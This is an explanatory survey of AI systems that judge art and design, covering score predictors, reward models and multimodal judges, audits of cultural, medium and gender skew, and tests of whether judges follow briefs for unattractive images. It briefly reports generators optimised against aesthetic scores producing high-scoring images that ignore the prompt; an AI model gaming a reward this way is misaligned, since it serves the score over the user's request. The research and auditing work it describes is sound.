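# Where automated aesthetic judgment fails: bias, sycophancy and cultural skew in AI evaluations of art and design

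## What automated aesthetic judges are and what counts as a failure

An automated aesthetic judge is an AI system that judges how good a picture or design looks. It may give a score, choose between works or write a critique. Computer scientists have worked on such systems for decades, and for most of that time the systems gave scores. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) traces this practice to AVA, a large collection of rated photographs, after which researchers evaluated models by how closely their scores tracked human ones. Developers of image generators now also use scores to decide which pictures a generator learns from and which of its outputs users see, and people who draw or take photographs ask chat assistants to critique their work.

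The three common designs are the score predictor, the reward model and the general multimodal model. One practical difference is whether the judge has any information about what the picture was supposed to be.

### How each kind of judge reaches a verdict

A score predictor is a small model that rates an image with a single number. The best-known example, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, rates images from 1 to 10. The founder of the non-profit LAION trained it largely on ratings by photographers and AI enthusiasts. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An existing model called CLIP turns the image into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers computed so that similar pictures have similar lists. A small trained layer then turns the list into a score.

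*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which that last step is a weighted sum. For a toy embedding of three numbers (0.2, −0.5 and 0.8), learned weights of 3, 1 and 2 and a constant of 4 give a score of 4 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 5.7. Training adjusts the weights only to bring such sums close to the average ratings that people gave. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so a photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a bridge.

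A reward model takes the prompt as well as the image, and it usually learns from choices instead of ratings. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) supplied an early public stock of them: over half a million examples, each with a prompt, two generated images and a label for the one the user preferred, or for a tie. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gathered 1.17 million comparisons. In their system a multimodal model processes image and prompt together, and a small network on top turns the result into a score, r. The standard formula for turning two scores into a predicted choice is

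P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose two pictures of a lighthouse in fog, A and B, score 2.0 and 0.9. The difference is 1.1 and the sigmoid of 1.1 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A three times out of four. During training, the penalty is −ln(0.75), about 0.29, if the annotator picked A, and −ln(0.25), about 1.39, if the annotator picked B. In the second case, the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

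The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 12 means very little without the score of another image for the same prompt. Ma and colleagues also refine the formula by having their model output a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single r, which lets it treat some comparisons as less certain than others.

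Some developers have gone back to absolute scores. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on choices between two images and another on scores from 1 to 5, then used each to train an image generator. They preferred the images from the generator trained with the second model, and explain that scores record how good an image is, not just which of two is better. They show the comparison in a handful of side-by-side pictures.

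The third kind of judge is a multimodal model, the general kind of AI model behind chat assistants, which takes images and text and answers in text. A user asks for its verdict in a written prompt, such as "rate this from 1 to 10". *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) examines how the model answers that prompt. Before the model prints a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible rating. If it puts 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, it prints 7, but the expected score is (0.2 × 6) + (0.5 × 7) + (0.3 × 8) = 7.1. For all six models tested, on both photograph collections, the expected score tracked human averages better than the printed digit did.

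The same model can also compare two works or write a paragraph about one. In *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot*, Jiang and Chen (2025) ask for a concrete description of both artworks before a critical judgment, because models that went straight to judgment tended to invent unsupported interpretations.

In practice, the three kinds of judge are used to build one another. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a paper on an image generator, reports distilling pairwise "human or model" judgments into an in-house scorer. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic score predictor to pick the top tenth of real photographs in each category, intending them to represent the upper end of quality in their reward model's data. A newer judge can therefore inherit an older one's preferences even if its documentation mentions only human preference.

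### Where the verdicts go

By volume, the largest use of automated aesthetic judges is filtering training data. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started from two web collections totaling about 2.8 billion images and dropped any that were small or had an aesthetic score below 5.0, which left roughly 91 million. The paper gives no separate figure for the aesthetic cut, so size may account for much of the loss. In the pipeline behind *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a multimodal model scores images from 0 to 100. After checks on text and prompt-following, the pipeline keeps the top 70% by aesthetics, a cutoff of about 74.

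*LACON* (2026) objects that filtering pipelines discard over half of the raw data, including rare concepts. It proposes keeping nearly everything and attaching the quality score as a label, so that the generator also learns what low quality looks like.

Systems also use scores to choose what people see. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues also use scores to choose the generator. Several generators attempt the prompt, and the one with the best average score produces further batches, from which the reward model again picks. Apple's *Generating high-quality thumbnails from videos*, sample code for app developers, scores about 100 frames of a video and, after removing near-duplicates, offers the top three as thumbnails.

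A judge's quirks matter more when developers train a generator on its scores than when they only filter existing pictures, because training moves the generator towards whatever the judge rewards. The generator makes pictures, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring pictures more likely next time. Black and colleagues did this with the LAION predictor in 2023. In a current version, Xu and colleagues use separate rewards for following the prompt, for aesthetics and for portraits, and the portrait reward explicitly targets "facial attractiveness". Abdel Magid and colleagues list known cases in which optimisation produced high-scoring images that ignored the prompt.

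Some leaderboards also use automated judges to rank models. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve AI model configurations by the scores a multimodal judge gave their pixel art on 100 tasks.

Finally, some automated judges give feedback to people who make things. Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026), in *Artly*, built a tool that lets digital artists upload an illustration, adjust a set of style tags and receive AI comments that follow those tags. Many people use a general chat assistant instead, as a photographer did in TechRadar's *I'm a professional photographer and asked ChatGPT to critique my photos*. This feedback may change what the person makes next, though it does not delete or promote an image.

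### Whether a judge of taste can be wrong

An obvious objection to calling any of this a failure is that taste has no right answer. On this view, when a system ranks a picture of a sunset above one of a scrapyard, the ranking is just one more opinion about taste, which cannot be wrong.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that aesthetics has no stable or universally accepted definition, and note that Fauvist, Expressionist and abstract art was rejected before it was recognized.

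One reply is that people agree more than the slogan suggests. Jiang and Chen accept that the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica* are hard to compare, but argue that a teacher has a basis for comparing drawings when a whole class draws the same kind of porcelain vase in cross-hatching. So they hold content and style fixed and ask experts to choose between pairs. They find usable agreement, partly because they exclude pairs on which the experts split evenly and drop whole tasks where too many choices run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A). Hong and colleagues had ten raters with professional art backgrounds rank all 1,200 pictures in their benchmark, then compared each rater with the average ranking of the other nine, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649, which is only partial agreement, and the automated judge fell within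 that range at 0.554.

A better reply does not depend on how much people agree. A forecast of which ice cream a customer will order can be wrong, even though there is no correct favourite. People who deploy an aesthetic judge constantly make similar forecasts and promises, such as that the score predicts what visitors will like or that the selected image is the one the client asked for. These claims can be false even if beauty is entirely subjective. The objection also makes the uses just described harder to defend, because if no ranking of pictures is better than any other, there is less reason to delete everything that scores under 5.0.

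Four tests follow, and none of them needs a universal standard of beauty.

An automated judge should match the ratings of the people whose taste it is meant to predict. A photography festival in Nairobi, for example, might use a judge's scores to predict how visitors will vote. If the judge ranks a photo of a mountain lake first, but visitors put the lake ninth and choose a crowded minibus at dusk, the prediction has failed, whichever picture is better.

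How well an automated judge agrees with people can depend on whose ratings it is compared with. Jadhav and colleagues averaged the scores of six multimodal models and compared them with human ratings of photographs and artworks, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. The models' average scored 0.835 against the average of about 25 raters per photograph, 0.600 against individual raters, and only 0.281 against individuals rating artworks. A developer could honestly cite the first figure to a stock-photo agency, but it would mislead an art collector.

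A judge that selects work for a client should also follow the brief, the instruction that says what the picture is supposed to be or do. Suppose a charity orders a cold, grey, badly lit photograph for a campaign about sleeping rough in winter. The judge rejects a picture that fits this description and picks one of the same street in golden evening light. The charity cannot use that picture, even though it may well agree that it is prettier. Guo and colleagues report that reward models make this kind of error when users ask for unattractive images. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider problem of whether an appealing image suits its purpose, audience and cultural setting. It uses 301 scenarios to test this skill and finds that specialist training in aesthetics does not reliably carry over to it. A score predictor cannot be tested this way because it receives no brief.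 It is therefore unsuitable as the sole judge of commissioned work, though it can still be used to sort holiday photographs.

A judge should also be stable, meaning that its verdict should not change when only irrelevant information does. If the same watercolour gets 6 out of 10 when the prompt mentions a student and 8 when it mentions a gallery artist, that is a framing effect, a change in the verdict caused by the prompt's description of the work. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which information is irrelevant, since that depends on the task. In a contest for under-twelves, for example, the painter's age is relevant.

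An automated judge clearly fails when its verdict depends on something with no aesthetic relevance, such as the digits used for scores or the order in which pictures appear. *Intern Lumina U2* uses letter codes for its judge's answers because the judge favoured particular digits. The *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* gives a model credit only if it identifies both the best and the worst picture in each of three shuffled orders. The strongest system did so in 26.5% of tasks, compared with 68.9% for human experts.

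The remaining test is whether a judge shows disagreement when people disagree. Suppose one poster's ratings are split evenly between 5 and 6, and another's are split evenly between 1 and 10. Both average 5.5. A judge that reports only 5.5 for each matches the averages but hides how sharply people disagree about the second poster, which a designer would want to know.

Losing the spread of human scores is a design choice. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* notes that NIMA, an older score predictor, learned to reproduce the whole distribution of scores. The LAION predictor learned from averages, which hide disagreement. Taylor and colleagues point out that the researchers who compiled AVA had found that photographs with widely split votes tended to be "non-conventional". For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues trained on annotated pairs only where confidence among annotators exceeded 95%. They did this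 because inconsistent labels can be mistakes, but Guo and colleagues answer that unusual tastes would show up in exactly the pairs this rule removes. The spread that HPSv3 attaches to its scores is unlikely to make up for this, because the model was trained on few annotated pairs that divided people. The probabilities inside a multimodal model don't measure human disagreement by themselves either. A probability of 0.5 on 7 expresses the model's uncertainty about which digit comes next, and it need not mean that half the public would choose 7.

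Some of the disagreement is surely noise, which a judge should average away, but some of it reflects consistent personal taste. A person's ratings can help predict their other ratings, which would not happen if their differences from the crowd were only noise. Jadhav and colleagues also built a version that starts from the ways other raters differ from the crowd and then adjusts to one person's own ratings. On artworks, adjusting to a hundred of those ratings raised the match with that person's remaining judgments from 0.421 to 0.627. On photographs, where most people's tastes lay closer to the average, the match rose only from 0.640 to 0.676.

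## Finding out whose taste a score has learned

If people's tastes differ in consistent ways, a score fitted to one group's ratings may predict another group's poorly. So anyone who plans to rely on a score should find out who gave the ratings and which kinds of picture get the highest scores.

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the history of the LAION predictor from a blog post, code, data files and a ten-minute video. They then studied its scores on three collections: captioned images from the web, the holdings of a large museum and an online encyclopedia of paintings. Anyone could use this method on a scoring model they can run themselves, if the developer has left some public trace of the training data.

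### Where the ratings came from

Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded LAION and built the predictor alone. It predicts how people will answer when asked how much they like an image, as he explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022).

About 60% of the 428,632 training images are photographs from *AVA*, which Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected from DPChallenge, an English-language website where photographers enter themed contests and score one another's entries. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures. According to Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, users made them by typing prompts into a bot, then rated the results from 1 to 10. Taylor and colleagues count 294 raters for this set, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% are logos rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann added them to help with pictures that contain text.

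According to the documentation for the AI-generated set, its raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably living in the United States and Europe, whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". The logo set has one sentence of documentation, and Taylor and colleagues found it only through an unlisted video in LAION's chat server. They conclude that the people who voted on the photographs between 2002 and 2012 were probably Western, because less than a third of the world was online then. The inference is reasonable given the site's language and period, but it isn't based on a count of voters.

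The sets also differ in how many people rated each image. An AVA photograph has 210 votes on average and never fewer than 78, while the typical picture in the other two sets has one. Multiplying images by average votes gives roughly 53.7 million votes from the photography site and about 215,000 from the AI enthusiasts, which is 0.4% of the total. But the predictor trains on one average per image, so the average of 200 photographers' votes counts the same as a rating one person typed into a chat window. As a result, the AI enthusiasts, who number at most 312, set the targets for 40% of the training images.

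Schuhmann then trained several model designs and looked at how each one sorted web images. He chose a linear model because its ranking looked best to him, even though some of the others predicted the ratings with slightly less error. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* contains this model as five layers in a row, with the nonlinear steps between them switched off. A chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the five layers are equivalent to one. Schuhmann also relied on his own taste when he decided to include each training set once, instead of repeating the smaller ones to give them more weight.

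Taylor and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the predictor embodies the taste of one man. Schuhmann chose among models that had all learned from the same ratings, and nobody has published how much their rankings differed. If they differed little, his taste had little influence on the result. He admitted that he had lost some of the code and invited others to improve on the model, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026.

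### What a contest vote measures

A score on DPChallenge measures something narrower than how much someone likes an image. Each contest has a title and a short description, members score the entries, and the top three win ribbons. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, give the example of "Skyscape", a contest for photographs with the sky as their subject. Its 136 entries averaged 5.64. Entries in "Despair" averaged only 4.79. "Fear" and "Pain" were also near the bottom, and the researchers suspect that unhappy themes lower scores.

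A photograph that averaged 5.5 in the "Despair" contest beat that contest's average by 0.71, while one that averaged 5.5 in "Skyscape" fell 0.14 short of its contest's average. A DPChallenge member would call the first a strong entry and the second slightly below average, but both have a score of 5.5 in the LAION predictor's training data.

Votes also depend on how well a picture fits its contest's theme. Murray and colleagues found that voters tended to agree most in "free study" contests, which set no theme. They attribute this to voters in other contests disagreeing about whether entries fit the theme. A superb portrait of a cat might get low scores in a "Skyscape" contest, and the predictor would then train on the portrait and its scores without the theme.

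One fix would be to subtract each contest's average from the scores of its entries. That would be fairer to the despair photograph. But two contests open only to previous winners had averages among the five highest, and subtracting those averages would erase what is probably a real difference in skill. Murray and colleagues complained in 2012 that researchers took such scores for granted without studying the context in which people gave them. They published the contest titles alongside the votes, which made that context available to researchers.

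Averaging causes a different loss, because it hides disagreement among raters. Suppose ten people rate two album covers from 1 to 10. All ten give the first a 6, while the second gets five 10s and five 1s, for an average of 5.5. A predictor trained on averages learns to score the first cover higher, even though half of the raters gave the second a 10. A filter with a cutoff of 5.75 would keep the first and delete the second.

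Votes on DPChallenge rarely split that sharply. Murray and colleagues found that the votes for nearly all photographs form a rough bell curve around the average. Milder splits do occur, as with one entry in a contest called "Faceless", which averaged 5.46 with votes typically about 2.3 points away. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny while others may have found it rude. In the AI-generated and logo sets, the "average" is usually one person's opinion, so there is no disagreement between voters for it to hide.

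### Which paintings score highest

Taylor and colleagues mostly compare pictures that score above and below 6.5, a cutoff researchers often use for high quality. Schuhmann reports 1.2 billion web images that score at least 4.5 and only 625,000 that reach 6.5, about one in 1,900.

They ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, a volunteer-edited art encyclopedia. Most are by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 11.7% of cityscapes, 4.9% of portraits and 3.8% of landscapes. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.0. Between 4.9% and 5.9% of Realist, Romantic and Impressionist works reached 6.5, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works and 0.1% of Pop Art.

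The results for individual artists are stranger. Nearly all the works by two French painters of city streets passed: 208 of 214 by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard. Only one of the collection's 762 works by Picasso passed, and none of its 479 by Dalí or 107 by Warhol did.

Cortès and Blanchard painted less than half a percent of the collection but roughly a sixth of the works that scored above the cutoff. If WikiArt labels nearly all of their work as cityscape, then only about 163 of the other 4,218 cityscapes passed, or 3.9%, which is much the same as for landscapes. The evidence that the predictor scores city views higher in general is therefore weaker than it looks. The result for abstract painting is much stronger, because it holds for almost 5,000 works without exception.

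The LAION predictor seems to favour recognisable, ordinary views of places and people. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it really measures photorealism, which is a better description than "aesthetic quality" but doesn't quite fit their own figures. Impressionist works had a median score of 5.89 and Realist works 5.87, though paintings like Monet's look little like photographs. None of Dalí's works passed, though he painted many impossible scenes with great precision.

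A cutoff can also make a moderate difference look absolute. The median cityscape scored 5.97 and the median abstract painting 4.94, a gap of about one point, yet a cutoff of 6.5 keeps 539 cityscapes and no abstract paintings. Lower cutoffs matter more in practice. According to Schuhmann, the makers of the influential image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on images that scored 5 or above. At least half of WikiArt's abstract paintings would fall below that cutoff too.

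### Counts and rates at the Metropolitan Museum

WikiArt contains little non-Western art. The Metropolitan Museum of Art has a much broader collection, and Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from it. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a stained-glass piece and a tempera painting. None came from the departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

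An image from European Paintings was almost eight times as likely to pass as one from Asian Art. Asian Art had the most passing images of any department, 60 to European Paintings' 35, but it also has more than thirteen times as many images as European Paintings. The pass rates are 60 / 30,597, or 0.20%, for Asian Art and 35 / 2,289, or 1.53%, for European Paintings. The table gives the counts from Taylor and colleagues for ten of the nineteen departments, with the rates calculated from them.

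| Department | Images | Score 6.5 or above | Score 6.0 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 (1.53%) | 483 (21.1%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 (0.22%) | 548 (8.2%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 (0.20%) | 1,240 (4.1%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 (0.40%) | 474 (3.9%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 (0.02%) | 435 (0.71%) |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 15 (0.11%) |
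| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 (0.003%) | 12 (0.03%) |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 7 (0.02%) |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 3 (0.02%) |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |

The lower threshold of 6.0 is a useful check because so few images reach 6.5. The museum-wide rate at 6.5 is 0.07%. At that rate, the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would have had four or five passes, so its count of zero might be partly due to chance. At 6.0, the museum-wide rate is 1.3%, and the department would have had about 80 passes. It still had none, which chance can't plausibly explain.

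Lowering the threshold to 6.0 also narrows the gap between European Paintings and Asian Art, from almost eightfold to about fivefold. Because the threshold affects how large a bias appears, audits should report results at more than one threshold.

In 15 of the 19 departments, the median score was below 5, so at least half of each department's images would have missed the cutoff for Stable Diffusion's training data. The median for Greek and Roman art was 4.29, so at least half of those images would not have reached 4.5, the lowest score LAION accepted for any of its aesthetic collections.

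### Is it the culture or the medium?

Taylor and colleagues call the museum result an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor judges art by white Western tastes. They also mention that the predictor may instead favour flat, figurative pictures wherever they come from. A museum department mixes cultures and media, so if the predictor scores paintings well and pots badly, a department full of pots will score badly regardless of who made them.

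An invented case shows how large this effect could be. Two museum departments cover different cultures. One has 90 paintings and 10 pots, and the other has 10 paintings and 90 pots. A judge ignores origin and passes 20% of paintings and no pots, so the first department gets 18 passes and the second gets two. The gap between the cultures is ninefold, even though the judge treats their paintings alike. Statisticians call it confounding when a difference that seems to come from one factor (here, culture) comes from another that varies with it (here, the type of object).

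Several figures in the table support the rival explanation. European origin did not help sculpture and furniture, since only 0.03% of the European objects reached 6.0, compared with 0.11% of Islamic art. Greek and Roman art, which Western academies held up as a model for centuries, also did worse than Islamic art.

The way museums photograph objects may be part of the reason. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) points out that museums photograph sculptures with light from one side and an artificial backdrop, but light flat works evenly. A score predictor receives only the photograph, so it may well treat a Greek vase on a grey background like a listing in an online shop.

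But flatness can't be the whole explanation either. Only 0.71% of Drawings and Prints, a department of flat work, reached 6.0, compared with 4.1% of Asian Art, which includes a lot of pottery and sculpture. Colour may explain some of this gap, since many European prints are black and white.

In Asian Art, 60 works passed at 6.5, the same number as the Japanese woodblock prints, of which Hokusai made 32 and Hiroshige 23. Taylor and colleagues say that everything above that threshold came from Western or Japanese artists. So it seems that no Chinese, Korean or Indian work passed, although painters in all three traditions made flat pictures of landscapes and people.

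The success of the Japanese prints fits both explanations, so it doesn't decide between them. The prints are flat, colourful and full of scenery. They are also the Asian art that Western collectors and painters took up most eagerly in the nineteenth century, so a judge with Western taste would like them. The absence of Chinese landscape painting is harder to explain by flatness alone, though much of it is ink on silk or paper with little colour, and it looks less like a photograph than a Hiroshige print does.

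A better test would compare similar works, such as river landscapes in colour from France, Persia, China and Japan, all photographed flat and without frames. If the French ones still scored higher, medium could no longer be the reason. A developer could also retrain the predictor without the DPChallenge photographs, then without the AI-generated images, and repeat the museum test each time. That would help show which raters are behind which preference, something Taylor and colleagues accept an audit can't establish by itself.

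Whether a score prefers paintings to pots or French rivers to Persian ones matters a great deal to the person repairing it, because the two preferences call for different remedies. The distinction matters much less to the person whose art disappears from a training set, because a tradition whose finest work is in carpets, masks or carved wood loses out in either case.

Singh and colleagues suggest correcting for the effect of medium by comparing each work only with others of the same kind. They would subtract the medium's average score from the work's score and divide by the spread of scores for that medium. Suppose vases average 4.7 with a spread of 0.3, and oil paintings average 5.7 with a spread of 0.4. A vase that scores 5.2 gets (5.2 − 4.7) / 0.3 = 1.67, and a painting that scores 5.9 gets (5.9 − 5.7) / 0.4 = 0.5. The vase now ranks higher, although its raw score was lower. They recommend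 merging categories for media with fewer than 30 works, because an average over a handful of objects is unreliable.

This remedy assumes that every medium deserves the same share of high scores. That is a sensible policy for a museum's search page, since visitors should be able to find the best ceramics as well as the best paintings. But the remedy can't make the predictor better at telling good vases from bad ones. If the predictor scores vases with attractive backdrops highest, the remedy will move those vases to the top of the page.

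### Captions that mention women

Taylor and colleagues also examined the web images that LAION had already selected with the predictor. They compared the captions of images that scored 6.5 or above with those of the whole collection, in which every image scored at least 4.5. Their measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log( share of high-scoring captions with the word / share of all captions with the word )

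If 2% of all captions mention a word and 4% of the high-scoring ones do, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. If the word is equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero.

Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common above the cutoff than in the collection as a whole. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common there, while words for Jews and Muslims were less common.

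PMI is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many pictures are involved. The terms for white people and for Latino people had the same PMI, −0.95, but the high-scoring set has 9,617 captions with "white" or "whites" and 26 with the Latino terms. It has 15,706 that mention women, 102 with "gay", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". A generator trained only on those images would have almost no examples of some of these groups.

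Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the "male gaze", the idea that Western art has long presented women for the pleasure of a male viewer. The history of the training data offers a little support for this. Murray and colleagues noticed that four of the five DPChallenge contests with the most votes per photograph were about nudes or lingerie. However, the number of votes doesn't show how highly voters scored those photographs.

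Captions are also weak evidence about how the predictor responds to people. Much of the full collection comes from online shops and stock-photo agencies, while the high-scoring set draws more heavily on sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work. If captions on those sites mention women more often, women will seem to raise the score even if the predictor responds only to the style of the picture. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar problem with race. Captions that mention Asian or African people did better than those that mention Europeans, but caption writers often don't say when someone is white. To separate the effect of the person from that of the rest of the picture, a researcher needs images that differ only in the person, as in skin-tone tests of the same predictor.

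Whatever caused the skew, anyone who trained a generator on the high-scoring images gave it a larger share of pictures whose captions mention women. Taylor and colleagues worry about this because people now often use generators to make sexual images of women without their consent.

### An audit that found no effect of the artist's gender

Singh and colleagues tested whether a model rates art by women lower than art by men. They used 743 works by named artists from the Metropolitan Museum, 534 by men and 209 by women. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and a manual check of 100 artists found that 96 were labeled correctly.

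They tested two versions of CLIP with no added layer trained on human ratings. CLIP is the kind of model that supplies the LAION predictor's embeddings, but they didn't test the predictor itself. CLIP can measure how well an image matches a phrase, so they gave it ten phrases. Six of these formed three pairs, such as "an important masterpiece of fine art" and "a minor, forgettable work of art". For each image, the model divides a total of 1 among the ten phrases. If the masterpiece phrase gets 0.15 and the forgettable one 0.11, the work scores 0.04 on that pair. Its final score is the average over the three pairs.

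Works by men and women had very similar average scores. In OpenAI's version of CLIP, works by men averaged −0.0035 and works by women −0.0067. The gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation and wasn't statistically significant. A second version, trained on LAION's web data, gave a similar result. Gender also had no significant effect when the researchers held medium, century and the proportions of the picture constant.

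The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal, since a study of only six paintings would rarely find one even if the groups differed. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a gap larger than a size the researcher chooses. For both models, they could rule out gaps larger than a quarter of a standard deviation, but not gaps larger than a fifth.

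A fifth of a standard deviation is a small difference between averages, but it matters more when a system shows only the highest scores. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that a museum's website features works scoring above a fixed threshold, and that 1% of men's works pass it. If women's scores were lower by a fifth of a standard deviation, only about 0.58% of their works would pass. Men's works would appear at 1.7 times the rate of women's, and this audit could have missed the difference in scores that caused it.

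Singh and colleagues have a more basic doubt about their own result. Gender, medium, century and proportions together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. They conclude that the measure is "coarse" and "insensitive" and that their result doesn't prove the models fair. This seems right, because an insensitive measure can miss bias that exists. Before anyone relies on it to rule out bias, it should be able to detect a known difference, such as the one between works that curators regard as major and works they regard as minor.

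The sample also makes differences harder to find. The researchers had to leave out 618 works without a usable artist's name, and they say most of these were textiles, ceramics and woodwork, where much of women's work went unsigned. About three-quarters of the remaining works were paintings, and all six sculptures were by men.

Their labels for medium are rough, too, since they assigned them by searching the catalogue text for words such as "canvas" and "panel". They report 236 textiles among the unattributed works alone, but the category that should contain textiles has only 115 of the 1,500 objects they collected. Either one of the counts is wrong or many textiles were labelled as something else. Holding medium constant is less effective when the labels are unreliable.

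This audit concerns a different score and a different question from the audit by Taylor and colleagues, so it neither confirms nor contradicts theirs. Its most useful lesson is that auditors should compare works within a medium, state how large a gap they could have missed, and check that the score can detect anything at all.

### Asking about the raters

Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) is good practice for asking about raters. The Chinese technology company built its own aesthetic score and tested it on 1,000 images that human annotators had ranked. Baidu's score reached 0.74 and the LAION predictor only 0.29, where 1 would mean an exact match with the annotators' order.

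Baidu recruited annotators with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, many from leading Chinese art schools, and admitted only those who passed a test of aesthetic judgment. The company says that this sensitivity varies a lot between people and that training alone can't reliably improve it. But a test of taste needs an answer key, so it selects people whose taste matches that of whoever wrote the key.

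Baidu's score also learned from ratings that the company collected itself, with the same method and kind of screening, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. Its 0.74 shows that it learned the taste of Baidu's annotators fairly well, while the LAION predictor's 0.29 shows that it had learned other people's taste. For a shop whose customers resemble the members of DPChallenge, the LAION predictor might well do better than Baidu's score.

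It also helps to ask what the raters compared and what they were looking for. Baidu's annotators saw two images at a time and picked the more pleasing one, with no brief or theme. About half of the test images were photographs, and nearly a quarter were illustrations or anime. Separately, Baidu reports that the LAION predictor tends to score AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots too highly. This need not contradict the preference for realism that Taylor and colleagues describe, because a score can put street scenes above abstract paintings in one collection and anime above film photography in another.

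Baidu's evidence for this bias is a small set of pictures that it chose to illustrate the point. The company attributes the bias to the predictor's training data, which it says came from communities that share AI-generated images. Only about a third of the data did. Most of it came from DPChallenge, and Baidu itself criticises collections from that site for leaning towards Western photographic traditions.

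A score also depends on how its developer handled disagreement among annotators. Baidu first had several annotators work on the same pool of images and found that their different standards made the results inconsistent. It now has each annotator rank a separate set alone and combines the labels later. This makes each person's ranking more consistent, but it doesn't make the annotators agree. A buyer should ask how many people rated each image, how much their ratings differed, and what the developer did about it. Schuhmann averaged the ratings, while HPSv3 dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

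A buyer should also ask who chose the final version of the score and why, since Schuhmann's preferred model did not have the lowest error. Most importantly, the buyer should ask how much the raters have in common with the people who will look at the pictures. For example, a hospital that wants calming images for a children's ward has little reason to trust the ratings of DPChallenge photographers or art academy graduates until it has asked some of the children.

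## Checking whether a judge follows a brief that asks for something unattractive

Some briefs ask for a picture that most people would dislike, such as a grainy, underexposed film frame. To test whether a judge follows such a brief, a tester needs the brief, an image that meets it, and a prettier image that doesn't.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, ran this test on six reward models and three other judges.

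### Two prompts and two pictures

The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions, and used each caption as a plain prompt. To make a second prompt from each caption, they drew two to four traits at random from about a dozen, such as clarity, lighting, colour and emotion. They took descriptions of what earns a bad rating on those traits from an existing reward model's labelling guide, and used Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, to work them into the caption. A caption about a man on a bicycle might become a request for the same man in murky light and clashing colours. An image generator made one picture from each prompt, and the reward model scored both pictures against the second prompt.

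In one published pair, HPSv3 scored the conventional picture 14.56 and the one that fitted the request 11.89. Under the standard formula, which takes the sigmoid of the 2.67-point gap, these scores predict that about 94% of annotators would choose the conventional picture even with the request in front of them. Accounting for the spread that HPSv3 attaches to each score would bring the prediction somewhat closer to 50%.

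That forecast may be correct. Guo and colleagues established which picture fits the request, but not which one HPSv3's annotators would have preferred. A reward model can predict people's choices well and still pick the wrong picture for the client, so a developer's figures for agreement with human preference can't replace this test.

### Newer versions did worse

The table shows how often each judge chose the picture that fits the second prompt. The last column gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

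| Judge | What it learned from | Right choices | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Matching images with text | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-Chat | General training | 85.3% | not reported |
| PickScore | Human choices | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS | Human choices | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Human choices | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | Human choices | 70.6% | 0.580 |
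| HPSv2.1 | Human choices | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Human choices | 38.1% | 0.385 |

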